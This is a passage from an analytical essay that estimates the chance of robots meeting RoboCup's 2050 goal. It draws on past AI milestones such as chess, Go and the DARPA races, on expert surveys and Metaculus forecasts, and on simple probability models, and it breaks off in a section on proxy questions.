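In the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet*, Levy recalls that before 1977 no program was good enough to make a formal match worthwhile. His match against CHESS 4.7 began in Toronto on 26 August 1978, and he won 3½ to 1½, according to the Chess Programming Wiki. He won three games, drew one and lost one. Levy collected the money because the bet was about a match. If a single game had been enough, McCarthy would have had a good claim to it.

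In 1973 Levy also forecast that he would still win if the bet were extended by ten years, and he was narrowly right. He lost to the program Deep Thought in December 1989, by which time he hadn't competed seriously for over a decade, as the Chess Programming Wiki notes. But he wrote in the same year as his forecast that an electronic world champion belonged in science fiction, and one arrived only 24 years later. Although he knew computer chess as well as almost anyone, his judgement was good for about 15 years ahead but not for 25.

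Ing Chang-ki, a Taiwanese businessman, sponsored yearly tournaments for Go programs. The first was held in Taipei in 1985, with eight programs playing on 9×9 boards, according to computer-go.info's *Ing 1985*. A full 19×19 board has more than four times as many points. The top prize eventually reached NT$40 million, well over US$1 million, and Ing's organisation offered it only through 2000.

Descriptions of the prize differ on the opponent. Smart Games, a maker of Go software, describes a best-of-seven match against a top professional, while computer-go.info's *Million-dollar prize on offer* describes games against three young, recently qualified professionals. No program came close to meeting either condition, so the discrepancy never mattered. Weaker Go players receive a handicap of extra stones at the start, and the programs never got past the eight-stone stage. Computer-go.info's *2000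 Ing Computer Goe World Championships* reports that the winning program at the final championship, in November 2000, lost three games to local youngsters despite a nine-stone handicap.

Six years later, the Taipei Times (2006) still reported that no program had come close. Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo then beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016, according to Wikipedia's *Computer Go*. AlphaGo would have won the prize about 15 years late under either description of the opponent. A forecaster in 2006 who looked only at results against professionals would have had little reason to expect a win within ten years.

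### Military vehicles and the DARPA races

Congress set its one-third target in the defence authorisation act for 2001 (Public Law 106-398), passed in October 2000. *Evolving U.S. Department of Defense (DoD)*, a paper on the military's policy for unmanned systems, attributes such laws partly to advances in technology and partly to concern about how the Pentagon coordinated and managed its robotics work. So the figure was a goal rather than a forecast.

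The law allowed remote control, so the vehicles didn't have to drive themselves, but the Army still missed the target by a wide margin. Defense Daily's *Army UGVs Must Meet ‘Specific’ Roles, Official Says* reports that Heidi Shyu, then the Army's head of acquisition, called the target "pretty aggressive" and said it had proved too expensive and technically difficult. The Army had found unmanned vehicles useful for particular jobs, such as dealing with roadside bombs, but it had little reason to replace a third of its fleet just to meet a legal requirement.

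DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, created its Grand Challenge partly to help reach that target. In March 2004 it offered $1 million for a vehicle that could drive itself across 142 miles of the Mojave Desert. The best entry, from Carnegie Mellon University, traveled a little over 7 miles. In October 2005 DARPA doubled the prize and set a 132-mile course. Stanford University's car, Stanley, finished in just under seven hours, and four other vehicles completed the course, one of them after the time limit.

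The races and the Army's target aren't independent cases, because they belonged to the same effort. They came out differently because DARPA needed one vehicle to finish once, whereas Congress needed the Army to buy, maintain and trust thousands of them. RoboCup's 2050 goal is closer to DARPA's, since one team has to win one match.

### Why the Fredkin Prize isn't in the table

In 1980 the computer scientist Edward Fredkin offered $100,000 for the first program to beat a reigning world chess champion. Deep Blue's creators won it in 1997. The prize included smaller awards for intermediate levels of play but had no deadline.

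The Fredkin Prize had no deadline, so it could never have counted as a failure. Adding it to the table would raise the success rate from 1 in 6 to 2 in 7, and a researcher could raise the rate as high as they liked by adding more undated prizes that somebody eventually won.

### What 32 forecasts from 2016 add

People remember the cases in the table because of how they turned out, so a list written before the results were known would be better evidence. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, has such a list in its *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), by its researchers Katja Grace and John Salvatier and three colleagues. The survey asked machine learning researchers when AI would be able to do various tasks. Each participant received a random subset of the questions.

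The survey counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year "if they chose to". This is a lower standard than the 2050 goal, which requires an actual win. In one version of the question, respondents estimated how many years it would take for each task to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible.

Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, checked 32 of these tasks against what AI systems had publicly done by February 2023. He estimated that the experts had expected about nine tasks to be feasible by then, and he judged that ten were. To score the forecasts, he rounded each one down to the nearest probability the experts had been asked about, which put 24 tasks at 10%, seven at 50% and one at 90%. The average Brier score was 0.21, although another version of his article gives 0.19.

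A score of 0.21 is better than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time, but that is an easy standard. Someone who had answered 28% for every task, matching the experts' overall expectation of nine in 32, would have scored 0.22. So the experts were good at estimating how many tasks would be achieved, but their score shows little ability to predict which ones. This is partly due to the rounding, because a task with a 50% date only slightly after the cut-off counted as a 10% forecast.

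Levermore also shuffled the forecasts at random among the tasks, got a score of 0.31, and concluded that the experts knew something about which areas would progress fastest. That score came from a single shuffle. The average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27, so his conclusion holds, but the experts' advantage is smaller than the 0.31 suggests. Moving every date 1.5 times further away or closer also made the score worse, which suggests that the dates weren't badly biased in either direction.

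Eight tasks had a 50% date within his window. AI systems had done four of them: grouping objects they hadn't seen before, sorting very large lists, answering factual questions and winning at poker. They had not done three video-game tasks or folded laundry. Four out of eight matches the 50% forecasts, though with so few tasks the match could easily be luck.

Levermore judged that none of the three physical tasks (folding laundry, assembling LEGO and running 5 km against a person) was feasible by February 2023, whereas 10 of the 29 digital tasks were. The experts had forecast only laundry folding by then, so this isn't evidence that they were too optimistic about robots in general. Still, he thought that AI had progressed more slowly than they expected in robotics and game playing, and faster in writing text and code.

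Levermore's verdicts are partly subjective, and he could only count what laboratories had disclosed. GPT-4 came out two weeks after his article. In a later comment, he said it probably met the standard for a high-school essay, which he had marked as missed, and that its abilities seemed to have been complete by February. On that basis, the correct total was 11.

Experts' answers also depend on whether a survey asks when AI will reach a milestone or how likely it is to do so by a given date. The researchers gave ten years as the time by which AI would have an even chance of writing a top-forty song. When the survey instead asked for the chance of this within ten years, the typical answer was 27.5%, not the 50% expected if the two questions were equivalent. Levermore compared the two kinds of question across ten tasks and found that answers were more pessimistic for five tasks when the survey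 asked for the chance, more optimistic for two and no different for three. A forecaster who asks experts about 2050 should therefore ask both ways.

### Milestones that came early

AI could do six tasks on the 2016 list well before their 50% dates: making a video from a photograph, transcribing speech, writing Python code, explaining moves in a game, answering open-ended questions, and answering questions that nobody had answered before. The experts had put each 50% date ten years away, and Levermore judged that AI could do all six tasks within about six and a half years. AI has since also reached the gold-medal standard at the mathematics olympiad.

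Experts have responded by moving their dates forward. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* repeated the 32 tasks that it had asked about a year earlier, and for most of them the researchers now expected AI to succeed sooner. The fourth edition came out in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the date by which researchers gave an even chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people moved as follows:

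| Survey | Date with a 50% chance |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2047 |
| December 2024 | 2042 |

The date moved 19 years closer in eight years. Three moves in the same direction suggest that the next will probably follow, and a forecaster who expects to move a date closer next year should move it now. But the answers depend heavily on wording. When the 2024 survey asked when all occupations could be automated, the answer was 2098, 56 years later than the date for what sounds like nearly the same achievement.

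Although the survey was published in 2026, the 1,580 researchers in the analysis answered it in December 2024. They were among the roughly 10% of invited researchers who responded. The organisers think people at the leading AI companies, who publish less than they used to, are probably underrepresented.

In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, likewise concluded that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The late arrival of the famous chess and Go milestones therefore doesn't mean that milestones always come late. But most benchmarks test software, which can improve without anyone building, charging or repairing a robot.

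### How the choice of cases changes the rate

The table below combines the six well-known milestones with the eight survey tasks that were due by Levermore's cut-off, treating the 50% date as the deadline. Laundry, the Army's vehicles and the two DARPA races count as physical.

| Cases | Met on time | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Six well-known milestones | 1 of 6 | 17% |
| The same, without the 2005 DARPA race | 0 of 5 | 0% |
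| Well-known milestones and survey tasks | 5 of 14 | 36% |
| Physical cases only | 1 of 4 | 25% |
| Digital cases only | 4 of 10 | 40% |
| Survey tasks only, with the famous cases removed | 4 of 8 | 50% |

The base rate could therefore be anywhere from 0% to 50%, and every row has some justification. The physical rate is especially sensitive to which cases are included. The Humanoid League's 2014 timetable had eight numerical targets set more than a year ahead, and the league met none of them. Adding these to the physical cases lowers the rate from 25% to 1 in 12, or 8%, although most of the eight targets were rules that the league could have changed at any time.

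Mixing goals with forecasts is also a problem because experts who give a 50% date expect to be wrong half the time, while DARPA and Congress chose dates to make people work hard. The 50% in the last row is mainly evidence that the experts' forecasts were well calibrated, not that half of ambitious goals succeed. If the famous cases are representative, the 17% is more relevant to RoboCup.

They probably aren't. Suppose that people meet a share r of all dated milestones, and that a met milestone becomes famous with probability a and a missed one with probability b. The share of successes among the famous cases is then

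ra / (ra + (1 − r)b)

If half of all milestones are met but a miss is five times as likely to become famous, only 1 in 6 famous milestones will have been met, the same share as in the table. Simon and Newell's forecast could be a miss that became famous because it failed, since writers often quote it as an example of overconfidence. If successes are instead five times as likely to become famous, a rate of 1 in 6 among famous milestones means that only about 4% of all milestones are met.

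Selection also happens within a case. Simon and Newell published several ten-year predictions, but the table includes only the one about chess. They also predicted that a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, which is as hard to judge as a Nobel-worthy discovery. Lists of milestones tend to omit such predictions and disputed claims about passing the Turing test, so they are weighted towards games and races with a clear winner.

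The remedy is to choose cases by a rule that ignores the outcome, such as including every task on the 2016 list. By mid-2026, the 50% dates had passed for 28 of the 32 tasks, so a new scoring could use 28 cases instead of the eight above. It would include two more physical tasks, the LEGO task and the 5 km race.

### What the successes had in common

The clearest pattern in these cases is that milestones with short horizons were met more often. Five of the ten milestones set less than ten years ahead were met on time, compared with none of the four set ten or more years ahead. If the five successes were distributed at random among the 14 cases, there would be about a 13% chance that all four long-horizon milestones were missed. The pattern is therefore suggestive, and it is plausible because people who set a date a year or two away usually know what the technology can already do.

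Short-range forecasts of digital milestones still go wrong. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, gave a 60% chance each to speech recognition being essentially solved and to progress on the video game StarCraft, and he later scored both forecasts as false. He noted that the StarCraft forecast could have counted as true on another plausible reading.

Digital tasks had a somewhat higher success rate than physical ones (40% versus 25%), but one more physical success would have reversed the order. A better reason to treat robots separately is that a program can play thousands of games overnight and be copied for almost nothing, whereas DARPA's competitors had to drive real vehicles through a desert and could wreck them.

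A paying sponsor doesn't guarantee that a milestone will be met. Ing and DARPA offered prizes of broadly similar size, but Ing's was never claimed, while a team won DARPA's second prize within two years. The main difference was how close the technology already was. Money also mattered in chess, though it came without a deadline. The Computer History Museum says that IBM was drawn by the recognition it would get for beating the champion, and began developing what became Deep Blue in late 1989, after programs had beaten two respected grandmasters. Sponsors of that kind arrive when victory seems near, so the lack of one today isn't strong evidence against a robot team meeting the 2050 goal.

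The chess and Go milestones required a willing human opponent, and someone always agreed to play in the end. Levy had bet money on the result, and Kasparov and Lee played for large prizes. According to Wikipedia, the strongest Go player who had agreed to a serious even match against a program before AlphaGo was Franz-Jozef Dickhut, a leading amateur. No milestone was missed because a human refused to play, since the programs weren't good enough for the question to arise. The base rates are therefore almost no help in predicting whether a national soccer team would agree to play robots.

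### Can so few cases support a rate?

These samples are arguably too small to mean anything. The 95% confidence interval for the underlying success rate is 0.4% to 64% with one success in six, and 13% to 65% with five in 14. Even these intervals are too narrow, since they assume that the cases are independent and that nobody chose them for being famous.

The cases can still rule some things out. If people usually met dated milestones, say 80% of the time, the chance of seeing at most one success in six would be

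0.2⁶ + 6 × 0.8 × 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.0016

or about 1 in 600. Selection would have to be very strong to explain that away. So the record is a good reason not to start from 80%, even though it can't distinguish 10% from 40%.

Small samples also need some protection against extreme answers. Five misses out of five don't mean that success is impossible. A common correction, Laplace's rule of succession, estimates the rate from s successes in n cases as

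(s + 1) / (n + 2)

This gives 1 in 7 (14%) for none out of five and 1 in 4 (25%) for one out of six. The rule assumes that every rate from 0% to 100% was equally likely before any cases were seen, which is generous for ambitious goals.

Larger samples exist, but they are less similar to RoboCup. *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record* examined 64 resolved yes-or-no questions about AI and 88 with numerical answers, and found that the site's forecasts clearly beat simple baselines. That is good evidence that people can forecast AI over the periods those questions covered. But Metaculus only launched in 2015, so none of the questions tested a forecast made decades ahead.

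No sample of past milestones can fix this problem yet. RoboCup set its 2050 goal about 52 years ahead, so a milestone with an equally long horizon would have to date from 1974 or earlier for its deadline to have passed. AI has been a named field only since 1956, and none of the cases here has a horizon close to 52 years.

With so few long-range cases, the length of each delay is more informative than a count of hits and misses. Simon and Newell allowed ten years for a computer to become chess champion, but it took nearly 40, about four times as long. Beating Levy took about twice the time allowed, as did Go, counting from Ing's first tournament. The Army's goal is still unmet after 1.7 times the time allowed. These ratios come from the same selected cases as the base rates, but they at least show whether a goal was slightly too ambitious or out of reach for a generation.

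## Estimating the probability that the goal is met

Past delays suggest that 2050 could be much too early, but a forecaster still has to turn this into a probability. Existing forecasts help only partly, because each concerns something slightly different from the official 2050 goal.

### What the RoboCup community expected

The 2023 survey *Current and Future Challenges in Humanoid Robotics* is the most detailed record of what people in RoboCup expect. Its organisers sent it to RoboCup's mailing lists and received 39 replies. The respondents included 17 students and 12 professors, and had spent an average of nine and a half years in RoboCup. Sixteen had experience in the Humanoid League.

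When the organisers asked in what year humanoid robots and people would first play a full game, the median answer was 2040. Most answers fell between 2025 and 2100. Two respondents gave dates in the past, and one wrote 9999, which the organisers took to mean never. For a match in 2050, 27 respondents expected the humans to win, eight the robots, and four a draw.

Eight of the 39 people (21%) predicted a robot victory, but that share isn't the group's estimate of the robots' chance of winning, because each person predicted a single score. If all 39 had given the robots a 40% chance, they could all have predicted a human win, and the share would have been zero. The question also assumed that there would be a match, so the answers leave out the risk that there won't be one.

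Respondents who expected a human win predicted a median margin of five goals. If the humans averaged six goals a match and the robots one, and goals followed a Poisson distribution, the usual simple model for soccer scores, the robots would win about 1% of the time. Those who expected a robot win predicted a median margin of 2.5 goals, and two of the 39 thought the humans would fail to score. So even the optimists mostly imagined robots slightly better than the champions, whereas chess programs kept improving after Deep Blue until no person could compete with them.

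The survey predates the robots of 2025 and 2026. Respondents ranked locomotion as both the most important and the most difficult of 12 research areas, and robots have since improved quickly at it through learned walking and better commercial machines. Respondents to a new survey would probably be more optimistic. The results would be more useful if each person gave a probability instead of a score.

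### Researchers rarely give a number

Individual researchers have long been cautious about 2050. Manuela Veloso said in The New Daily's *Could robots soon beat humans in a World Cup?* (2014) that it was "hard to predict" but that "we are on the right path". Peter Stone wouldn't bet much either way in 2021, and when the computing society ACM (2025) asked what made him think the goal was achievable, he replied that he wasn't sure it was. He pointed to the large gap in physical agility and noted that computers mastered chess much later than predicted but Go earlier than many people expected.

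People disagree more openly in the newer statements. In NDTV's *Move Over, Lionel Messi! Robot Footballers Thrill Crowds In South Korea*, Thomas Röfer of B-Human says his team thinks robots can defeat humans by 2050. He mentions a company that showed a robot kicking as hard as a person, though the article gives no ball speed. Raúl Rojas led a team to two RoboCup titles and stopped building soccer robots in 2007. In El Universal's *¿Humanos vs robots en la Copa del Mundo 2050?* (June 2026), he calls the 2050 claim more of a slogan for attracting people.

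Röfer and Rojas could both be right, though neither gives a probability. Röfer is talking about what robots will be able to do, while a forecast of the 2050 goal also has to cover whether anyone arranges the match.

Joydeep Biswas, a roboticist at the University of Texas at Austin, says in a discussion that AIhub (2026) published in November that RoboCup's trustees play the robots every year and that winning used to be trivial. He wouldn't call the 2026 match hard, but says it is getting "less easy". These matches give a rough measure of progress. Because the trustees are researchers rather than athletes, his account is consistent with robots that are improving fast but are still far from the goal.

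### What Metaculus forecasters think

Metaculus does give numerical forecasts, and archived copies of its pages show how the forecasts for two of its soccer questions have changed. A dash means that the copy doesn't show the figure.

| Copy | Median date of a win over professionals | Quartiles | Forecasters | Shootout win before 2035 | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, September 2024 | April 2047 | — | — | 57% | 26 |
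| Metaculus, October 2024 | August 2048 | September 2039 and January 2063 | 9 | 75% | 29 |
| Metaculus, May 2025 | December 2044 | July 2036 and July 2058 | 9 | 75% | — |
| Metaculus, September 2026 | — | — | — | 55% | 39 |

The third question, on whether RoboCup will announce a win over professionals before 2050, was at 55% in September 2024 and May 2025. The shootout question was still at 75% in November 2025, when the figure appeared beside an old Metaculus question, *Will a human beat AlphaGo in 2017?* (2017).

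It would be a mistake to read these movements as news about robots. The median date for a win over professionals came more than three years closer between the two later copies, while the number of forecasters stayed at nine. One or two people changing their minds could have done that. If the individual forecasts have a standard deviation of σ years, the standard error of the median of n forecasts is roughly

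1.25σ / √n

If individual forecasts had a standard deviation of, for example, 10 years, the median of nine forecasts would have a standard error of about four years. With 100 forecasts, the standard error would be a little over one year.

The shootout question has more forecasters, but its estimate has moved even more. Between the first two copies of the page, three people joined and the estimate rose by 18 percentage points. Metaculus gave a range of 30% to 83% at the time, which suggests that the forecasters were divided. In a divided group, a few new forecasts can move the median from one camp to the other. The estimate fell to 55% by September 2026, after the best year humanoid soccer has had, so the fall probably had more to do with who was forecasting than with events on the field. The page also recorded a seven-point move within a single week.

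Forecasts from small groups can also contradict each other. In the October 2024 copy, interpolating between the quartiles gives about a 52% chance of a win over professionals before 2050, but forecasters gave a 55% chance that RoboCup would announce such a win by then. The second probability shouldn't be higher than the first, because RoboCup can't truthfully announce a win that hasn't happened. The gap is small, but a careful forecaster answering both questions would correct it.

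Prediction markets add little. One small play-money market, *Will the first fully AI-refereed soccer match take place before 2040?*, was at 88%. That figure is some evidence of how open soccer's governing bodies might be to AI, but refereeing software doesn't need the physical abilities that robot players do, such as running and withstanding tackles.

### Reading the chance off the quartiles

The Metaculus quartiles can still provide a starting point. Let m be the median date and u the upper quartile. The crowd gives a 50% chance of the event by m and 75% by u, so a straight line between them gives, for a date t,

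P(by t) = 0.50 + 0.25 × (t − m) / (u − m)

In the May 2025 copy, m is December 2044 and u is July 2058, about 13.6 years later. The start of 2050 is about five years after the median, so the chance by then is 0.50 + 0.25 × 5/13.6, or about 59%. By the end of 2050 it is 61%. A smooth curve (a lognormal distribution) fitted to the same quartiles gives 61% and 63%, so using a straight line makes little difference here.

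These figures are for a win over any professional players, and the official goal is much harder. A forecaster therefore has to estimate how likely the full goal is if robots beat some professional team by the end of 2050. Suppose that is 30%. The estimate for the 2050 goal is then

0.61 × 0.30 ≈ 18%

The 30% is invented. It could be far lower if the first win came in 2048 against a third-division side, which would leave two years to improve and to persuade the champions to play. It could be higher if robots beat professionals in the 2030s. The choice between the two Metaculus copies matters much less. The October 2024 quartiles give 54% by the end of 2050, and multiplying that by the same 30% gives 16%.

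### Adjusting a base rate

Another approach is to estimate the probability from earlier milestones. Of the six well-known ones, one (17%) was met on time. None of the four set ten or more years ahead was met on time, and for these Laplace's rule also gives 17%, or (0 + 1)/(4 + 2).

The forecaster then adjusts for evidence about RoboCup. This is easiest with odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A 17% chance is odds of 0.2. The forecaster multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the goal will be met divided by its probability if the goal will be missed.

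By 2026, universities could buy humanoids that walk reliably, and two teams could put 11 each on a field. If this much progress had an 80% chance in a world where robots reach champion level by 2050, and a 40% chance in one where they don't, the likelihood ratio is 2. The odds then rise from 0.2 to 0.4, a probability of 29%. A much larger ratio would be hard to defend, because one would also expect good but unathletic humanoids in 2026 if robots were on course to win in 2080.

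The base rate also leaves out the risk that the champions refuse to play. If they have a 40% chance of agreeing, which is again an illustrative figure, the estimate becomes

0.29 × 0.40 ≈ 11%

The record of delays suggests an even lower probability. The missed chess and Go milestones took two to four times as long as people had allowed. RoboCup allowed about 52 years, and taking twice as long would move the date to about 2102. But this method uses only milestones that people missed, so it always predicts a miss and is better used as a warning than as an estimate.

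### Multiplying the steps

The forecaster can also split the goal into three events that all have to happen by the end of 2050:

P(goal) = P(capable team) × P(champions agree, given a capable team) × P(robots win, given a match)

Unless "capable" is defined, the first and last factors will overlap. Here it describes a humanoid team that could hold its own in a top professional league and is safe enough to play against people. The second and third factors are conditional, so a forecaster who uses the probability that the champions would play today's robots will get a total that is much too low.

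A 50% chance of a capable robot team by 2050 is a defensible guess. Robots are improving quickly and there are 24 years left, but 14 of the 39 people in the RoboCup survey didn't expect the robots to score a goal in 2050. Biswas also says in the AIhub discussion that functioning general humanoids don't exist yet.

There is little evidence about whether the champions would agree to play robots. In April 2026 AIhub reported that a table tennis robot from Sony AI had beaten elite and professional players, so some top athletes will play a robot at a physical sport. A soccer match would be harder to arrange than a table tennis match because opponents collide, and a national association, the players' clubs and their insurers would all have a say. RoboCup tournaments offer no prize money, according to NDTV, so somebody else would have to pay for the match.

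RoboCup might also lose interest in a contest. In the early 2000s, Veloso tells AIhub, she tried to rephrase the goal so that robots would play alongside people in 2050 instead of beating them. The proposal didn't replace the official goal, but a future leadership worried about injuries might find it attractive. With the champions' agreement at 40%, and a 50% chance that a capable team wins the match, the estimate is

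0.50 × 0.40 × 0.50 = 10%

A draw counts as a failure, so the chance of winning has to be lower than the chance of not losing.

### How much each guess matters

In the table, one input changes at a time and the others stay at their central values. All the inputs are illustrative except the three starting base rates, which come from earlier milestones. The lowest base rate, 8%, is for physical milestones, including the Humanoid League's timetable. The highest, 36%, is for the well-known milestones and the survey tasks combined.

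| Method | Input | Low value and result | Central value and result | High value and result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus quartiles | Full goal met, given a win over professionals | 10%: 6% | 30%: 18% | 60%: 37% |
| Base rate | Starting rate | 8%: 6% | 17%: 11% | 36%: 21% |
| Base rate | Likelihood ratio for recent progress | 1: 7% | 2: 11% | 4: 18% |
| Base rate | Champions agree | 10%: 3% | 40%: 11% | 80%: 23% |
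| Steps | Capable team | 20%: 4% | 50%: 10% | 80%: 16% |
| Steps | Champions agree | 10%: 2.5% | 40%: 10% | 80%: 20% |
| Steps | Robots win | 25%: 5% | 50%: 10% | 75%: 15% |

The estimate ranges from 0.5%, with all three steps at their low values, to 48%, with all three at their high values. A forecaster can get very different answers by adjusting the inputs, so it is worth writing them down before looking at the product.

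The champions' agreement to play has the widest range in the table because it has the least evidence behind it. Roboticists know most about the first step, and most of their public statements are about it. A forecaster would probably learn more from asking ten national associations what it would take for them to play than from asking ten more roboticists about walking.

The central results of 18%, 11% and 10% average 13%. The closeness of these results doesn't strongly confirm them, because the same person could choose all the inputs and the last two methods both use the 40% figure for agreement. Still, about 13% is a reasonable opening forecast, and anything between 5% and 30% would be easy to defend.

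### Does this fit with forecasts of general AI?

Many forecasters expect AI to match people across a wide range of tasks long before 2050, so a low probability of meeting the robot soccer goal might look inconsistent.

Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021) describes an early Metaculus question of this kind. It required a single system to pass a Turing test, score at least 600 on the mathematics SAT, do well on a test of language comprehension and play the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The median forecast at the time was 2036. None of these tasks needs a body, so even a correct forecast of 2036 would be little evidence of robots' ability to run or tackle.

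Metaculus also has a harder question on the "first general AI system", which includes a robotics test of assembling a detailed model car from instructions. On Metaculus's list of questions for 26 July 2026, its median was October 2032, with about 1,900 forecasters. This is 12 years earlier than the median for a win over professional soccer players in the May 2025 copy of that question. Both dates could be right if athletic robot bodies take about another decade after general AI, but the soccer question had only nine forecasters, too few to show that anyone reasoned this way.

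Forecasts for human-like robot bodies tend to be later than those for AI software. *When will a humanoid robot be created that the general public judges* (2023), a Metaculus question about a robot the public judges indistinguishable from a human, had a median forecast of February 2050 in a copy from December 2024, with 63 forecasters and quartiles of 2037 and 2073. Although the RoboCup goal requires playing soccer rather than having a convincing face, the date suggests that forecasters expect robot bodies to lag well behind AI software.

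The forecaster can check the 13% more directly. Suppose there is a 70% chance of general AI by the end of 2040, and only a 3% chance of meeting the 2050 goal without it. If x is the chance of meeting the goal given general AI by 2040, then

0.70x + 0.30 × 0.03 = 0.13

and x is about 17%. So anyone who holds these views must think that, even after a decade or more of general AI, the robots would fail five times out of six. That is a strong claim if the only obstacle is skill. It is easier to accept if general AI makes a capable team 80% likely, the champions then have a 30% chance of playing, and the robots have a 70% chance of winning, because those figures multiply to 17%. A forecaster who expects general AI soon and thinks the champions would gladly play should be well above 13%.

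The December 2024 survey of AI researchers can support either a high or a low chance of a capable team by 2050. Its date for an even chance of machines doing every task is 2042. Taken literally, that includes professional soccer, which would put the chance of a capable team by 2050 above 50%. But its date for automating all occupations, which presumably include professional athlete, is 2098, which suggests a lower chance.

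### If AI systems do the research

The best argument for a higher forecast is that AI could take over much of the research. A large part of recent progress came from software. Rojas told El Universal that the growth curve changed in 2012 with deep neural networks, and that training them would have been impossible without graphics processors. Biswas credits walking controllers trained in simulation, but says better hardware was also necessary. Booster Robotics, which sells robots to many of the teams, says leading teams can now concentrate on perception, decisions and teamwork instead of building machines from scratch (Jiang 2026, *Chinese team defends RoboCup 2026 title*).

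AI systems could do much of that work. They could write simulators, design training rewards, test thousands of variations overnight and transfer the best ones to real robots. If they also designed better motors, the hardware would improve too.

The part of the work that AI can't speed up limits the total gain. Let h be the share of research time that depends on physical work, such as building parts, wearing them out and testing robots with people. If AI makes everything else s times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

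1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

This is Amdahl's law. Suppose AI takes over the non-physical work at the end of 2032 and does it ten times faster. If half of the work is physical, research overall goes only 1.8 times faster. The 24 years to the end of 2050 would then contain about 39 years of progress at the present pace, and even infinitely fast software research would raise that only to 42. If a fifth of the work is physical, the same 24 years would contain about 70 years of progress. The result depends heavily on h, the physical share of the work, which nobody has measured for robot soccer.

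Commercial investment could make robot hardware cheaper. *China's robot sports craze could eventually put humanoids in homes* (Whiteman and He, 2026) reports that China has more than 150 humanoid robot companies. NDTV cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that about 930 million humanoids will be at work by 2050. Producing even a hundredth of that number would make motors and batteries far cheaper.

But those robots are supposed to do repetitive, structured tasks. A warehouse robot doesn't need to sprint, head a ball or survive a tackle, so buyers may never pay for machines that can. Booster's founder, Cheng Hao, tells Whiteman and He that soccer is a niche market and a way to test technology for factories and homes. Once his robots sell there, he may have little reason to keep improving their shooting. Investors could also give up on the human shape. Biswas says that humanoids are rarely the right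 choice for practical jobs today, since a wheeled base is more stable and easier to control. Sabine Hauert, a roboticist at the University of Bristol, says in the same AIhub discussion that robotics exhibitions were once full of drones, then robot dogs, and now humanoids and hands.

Faster research also wouldn't ensure that the champions agree to play, and it might make them less willing. Stone told the BBC that there is always a buzz when AI gets close to human level at something, and that interest falls afterwards. Sponsors would pay most for a match that either side could win. If robots improved as fast as the automated-research argument suggests, such a match might be possible for only a year or two, and champions who agreed to play after that would lose heavily.

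A last set of illustrative numbers shows how much depends on this. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a capable team by 2040 and a 30% chance that one first appears between 2041 and 2050. An early team has more time to arrange a match and to improve, so give it a 60% chance of a match and a 90% chance of winning it, against 30% and 40% for a late team. The total is

0.20 × 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.30 × 0.40 ≈ 14%

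If automated research raises the chance of an early team to 50%, with a 20% chance of a late one, the total doubles to 29%. But if the champions have only a 20% chance of agreeing to play, whether the team is early or late, the total falls to 11%, which is lower than it was without automated research.

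## Keeping the forecast up to date for decades

Unless the robots win early, nobody can score a 13% forecast for the 2050 goal for another 24 years. Forecasters need earlier ways to check whether their forecasts are any good. They also need a routine for revising them that other people can take over, since some of the forecasters will have retired or died by 2050.

### How well people forecast 25 years ahead

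Evidence on long-range forecasts is scarce, because an experiment on ten-year forecasts takes ten years to produce results. Writers on the subject therefore tend to list a few famous successes or failures, according to Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*.

In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored old forecasts that had come due. They had asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders. The table compares specialists in each subject with the other forecasters, using Brier scores averaged over all three periods.

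| | Nuclear status | Borders |
|---|---|---|
| Cases that changed within 25 years | 12% | 23% |
| Brier score, specialists | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Brier score, other forecasters | 0.057 | 0.092 |
| Rise in Brier score per extra year of horizon | 0.002 | 0.005 |

Specialists did better than generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. In both subjects they beat a benchmark that used the true frequency of change, which nobody could have known in advance. For the 25-year nuclear forecasts, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* gives specialists a ranking score of 0.97, against 0.89 for generalists. A score of 0.97 means there is a 97% chance that specialists gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen country that changed than to a randomly chosen one that didn't.

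These results show that some people can forecast some things 25 years ahead. They give less reason to trust forecasts of the RoboCup goal, because Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose subjects that change slowly, and the forecasters could score well by ranking countries from more to less likely. A RoboCup forecaster has only one event, so there is nothing to rank. The samples were also small, with only four nuclear specialists in 1988, and the forecasters worked quickly.

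Based on this study, a RoboCup forecast should include both roboticists and generalists, since specialists weren't always better. It should also let forecasters give probabilities in finer steps. Tetlock and colleagues used steps of 10 percentage points, so 13% and 6% would both round to 10%, and 65% of the answers were zero.

Tetlock and colleagues also discuss how risk adds up over time. If an event has the same chance f each year, its chance of happening within T years is

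1 − (1 − f)ᵀ

so a yearly chance of 1% becomes 63% over a century. A 13% chance over 24 years corresponds to about 0.6% a year. With a constant yearly chance, a forecaster who had seen no robot victory by the end of 2040 should lower the forecast to about 6%. But the robots have almost no chance of winning in the next few years, and most of the 13% belongs to the 2040s. The lack of a victory by 2040 is therefore hardly news, and the forecast should depend on how good the robots are by then.

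### Choosing questions that resolve sooner

A proxy question is useful only if its answer would change the forecast for 2050. Suppose the chance of a yes is r, and the forecast for 2050 would become a after a yes and b after a no. The present forecast p has to be the average of the two:

p = ra + (1 − r)b

The answer can be expected to improve the Brier score of the 2050 forecast by

r(1 − r)(a − b)²

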